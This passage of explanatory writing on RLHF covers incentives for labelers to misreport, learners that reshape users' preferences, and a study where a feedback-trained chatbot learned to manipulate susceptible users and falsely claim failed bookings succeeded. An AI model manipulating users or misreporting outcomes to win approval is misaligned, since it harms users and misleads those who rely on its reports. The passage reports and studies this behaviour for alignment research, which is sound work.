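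Because the learner has to estimate the weights, a small incentive to lie remains. With d features and n comparisons per labeler, the possible gain is at most of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that is larger when the labeler's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. The loss in average benefit is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term has a similar coverage factor. With 25 features and 100 labelers, the first term is 0.5. Ignoring constants and coverage, the second term falls to 0.5 only after a million comparisons from each labeler.

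The first term comes from using a median in place of an average, and the proof assumes the two are close when there are many labelers. This assumption is reasonable if tastes are spread symmetrically, but in the earlier Pell Grant example they are not. There, 80% of users lose one point and 20% gain ten, so the median is −1 and the average is 1.2, however many people take part.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) leave out the problem of estimating preferences and look for rules that are exactly strategyproof. Under one rule, people vote separately on each pair of answers, and only which answer each person prefers counts. Exaggeration then has no effect, but a strong preference also counts no more than a weak one, so the 80% would still outvote the 20%. Another rule follows the preferences of a randomly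 chosen person. A single model can reproduce that rule's average effect, but it would still miss the compromise in the example with ten favourites.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead adjusts how answers are combined over time so that honest workers gain more long-term influence or payment. None of these methods corrects an honest mistake that most labelers share.

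### Preferences that the learner can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that can change what a person wants. In its main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would come to want them if a system showed them to him. He rates the first one at −100 and each later one at 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories for three rounds earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A learner that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at the time will therefore show him conspiracy theories and change what he wants.

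Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person judges the outcome.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early views and can still reward influence |
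| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their views develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Can reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose, and the system can still push the person away from it |
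| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become must prefer the result to inaction | May permit only inaction |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the first objective. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the second, because evaluators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Training against a fixed reward model for a long time can resemble the third. If Bob believed conspiracy theories when he gave his ratings, a system trained this way would keep showing them to him even after he stopped believing them.

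The third objective can also push people away from their initial views. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

Changing how far ahead the learner plans helps prevent only some kinds of influence. A learner that looks two rounds ahead gains nothing by changing Bob, since −100 + 100 = 0. But a short horizon can favour clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple problems where a person's mind can change only once and permanently, a learner with a long enough horizon will cause the change if the changed person gives higher ratings on average than the unchanged person ever could.

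### Training on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful wishes and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Optimising for user feedback can produce sycophancy even when users' preferences never change, but this chatbot also learned to influence what some users did.

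In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. Taking a median over all users wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a learner that can recognise the 2% can learn separately what earns their approval. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Using AI judges to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem.

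The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad behaviour and made them easy to recognise, so the experiment doesn't show how common this would be with real users. A learner can also affect its feedback without changing anyone's mind. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that when better answers also tend to have an unwanted trait, RLHF can reinforce the trait even though raters don't want it.

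As with sycophancy, a larger τ weakens the incentive to manipulate, but the average KL divergence can stay low even when the policy manipulates a small group of users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and 1% of the starting policy's answers to them are manipulative. If the trained policy manipulates them in every answer and treats everyone else as before, the average divergence is only about 0.09. Developers should therefore also check the divergence for different groups of users.

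Developers can also train the policy on a fixed reward model fitted to earlier ratings, so the policy can't raise its score by changing how users rate it later. However, those ratings may reflect what people expected of a weaker system, so the model may keep rewarding behaviour that is no longer an improvement. New ratings would correct this, but if they come from users the policy has already influenced, retraining the reward model on them lets that influence affect the policy's score. Comparisons from people who haven't used the system avoid this problem, though these people may still share a bias or be persuaded by the answers they are comparing.
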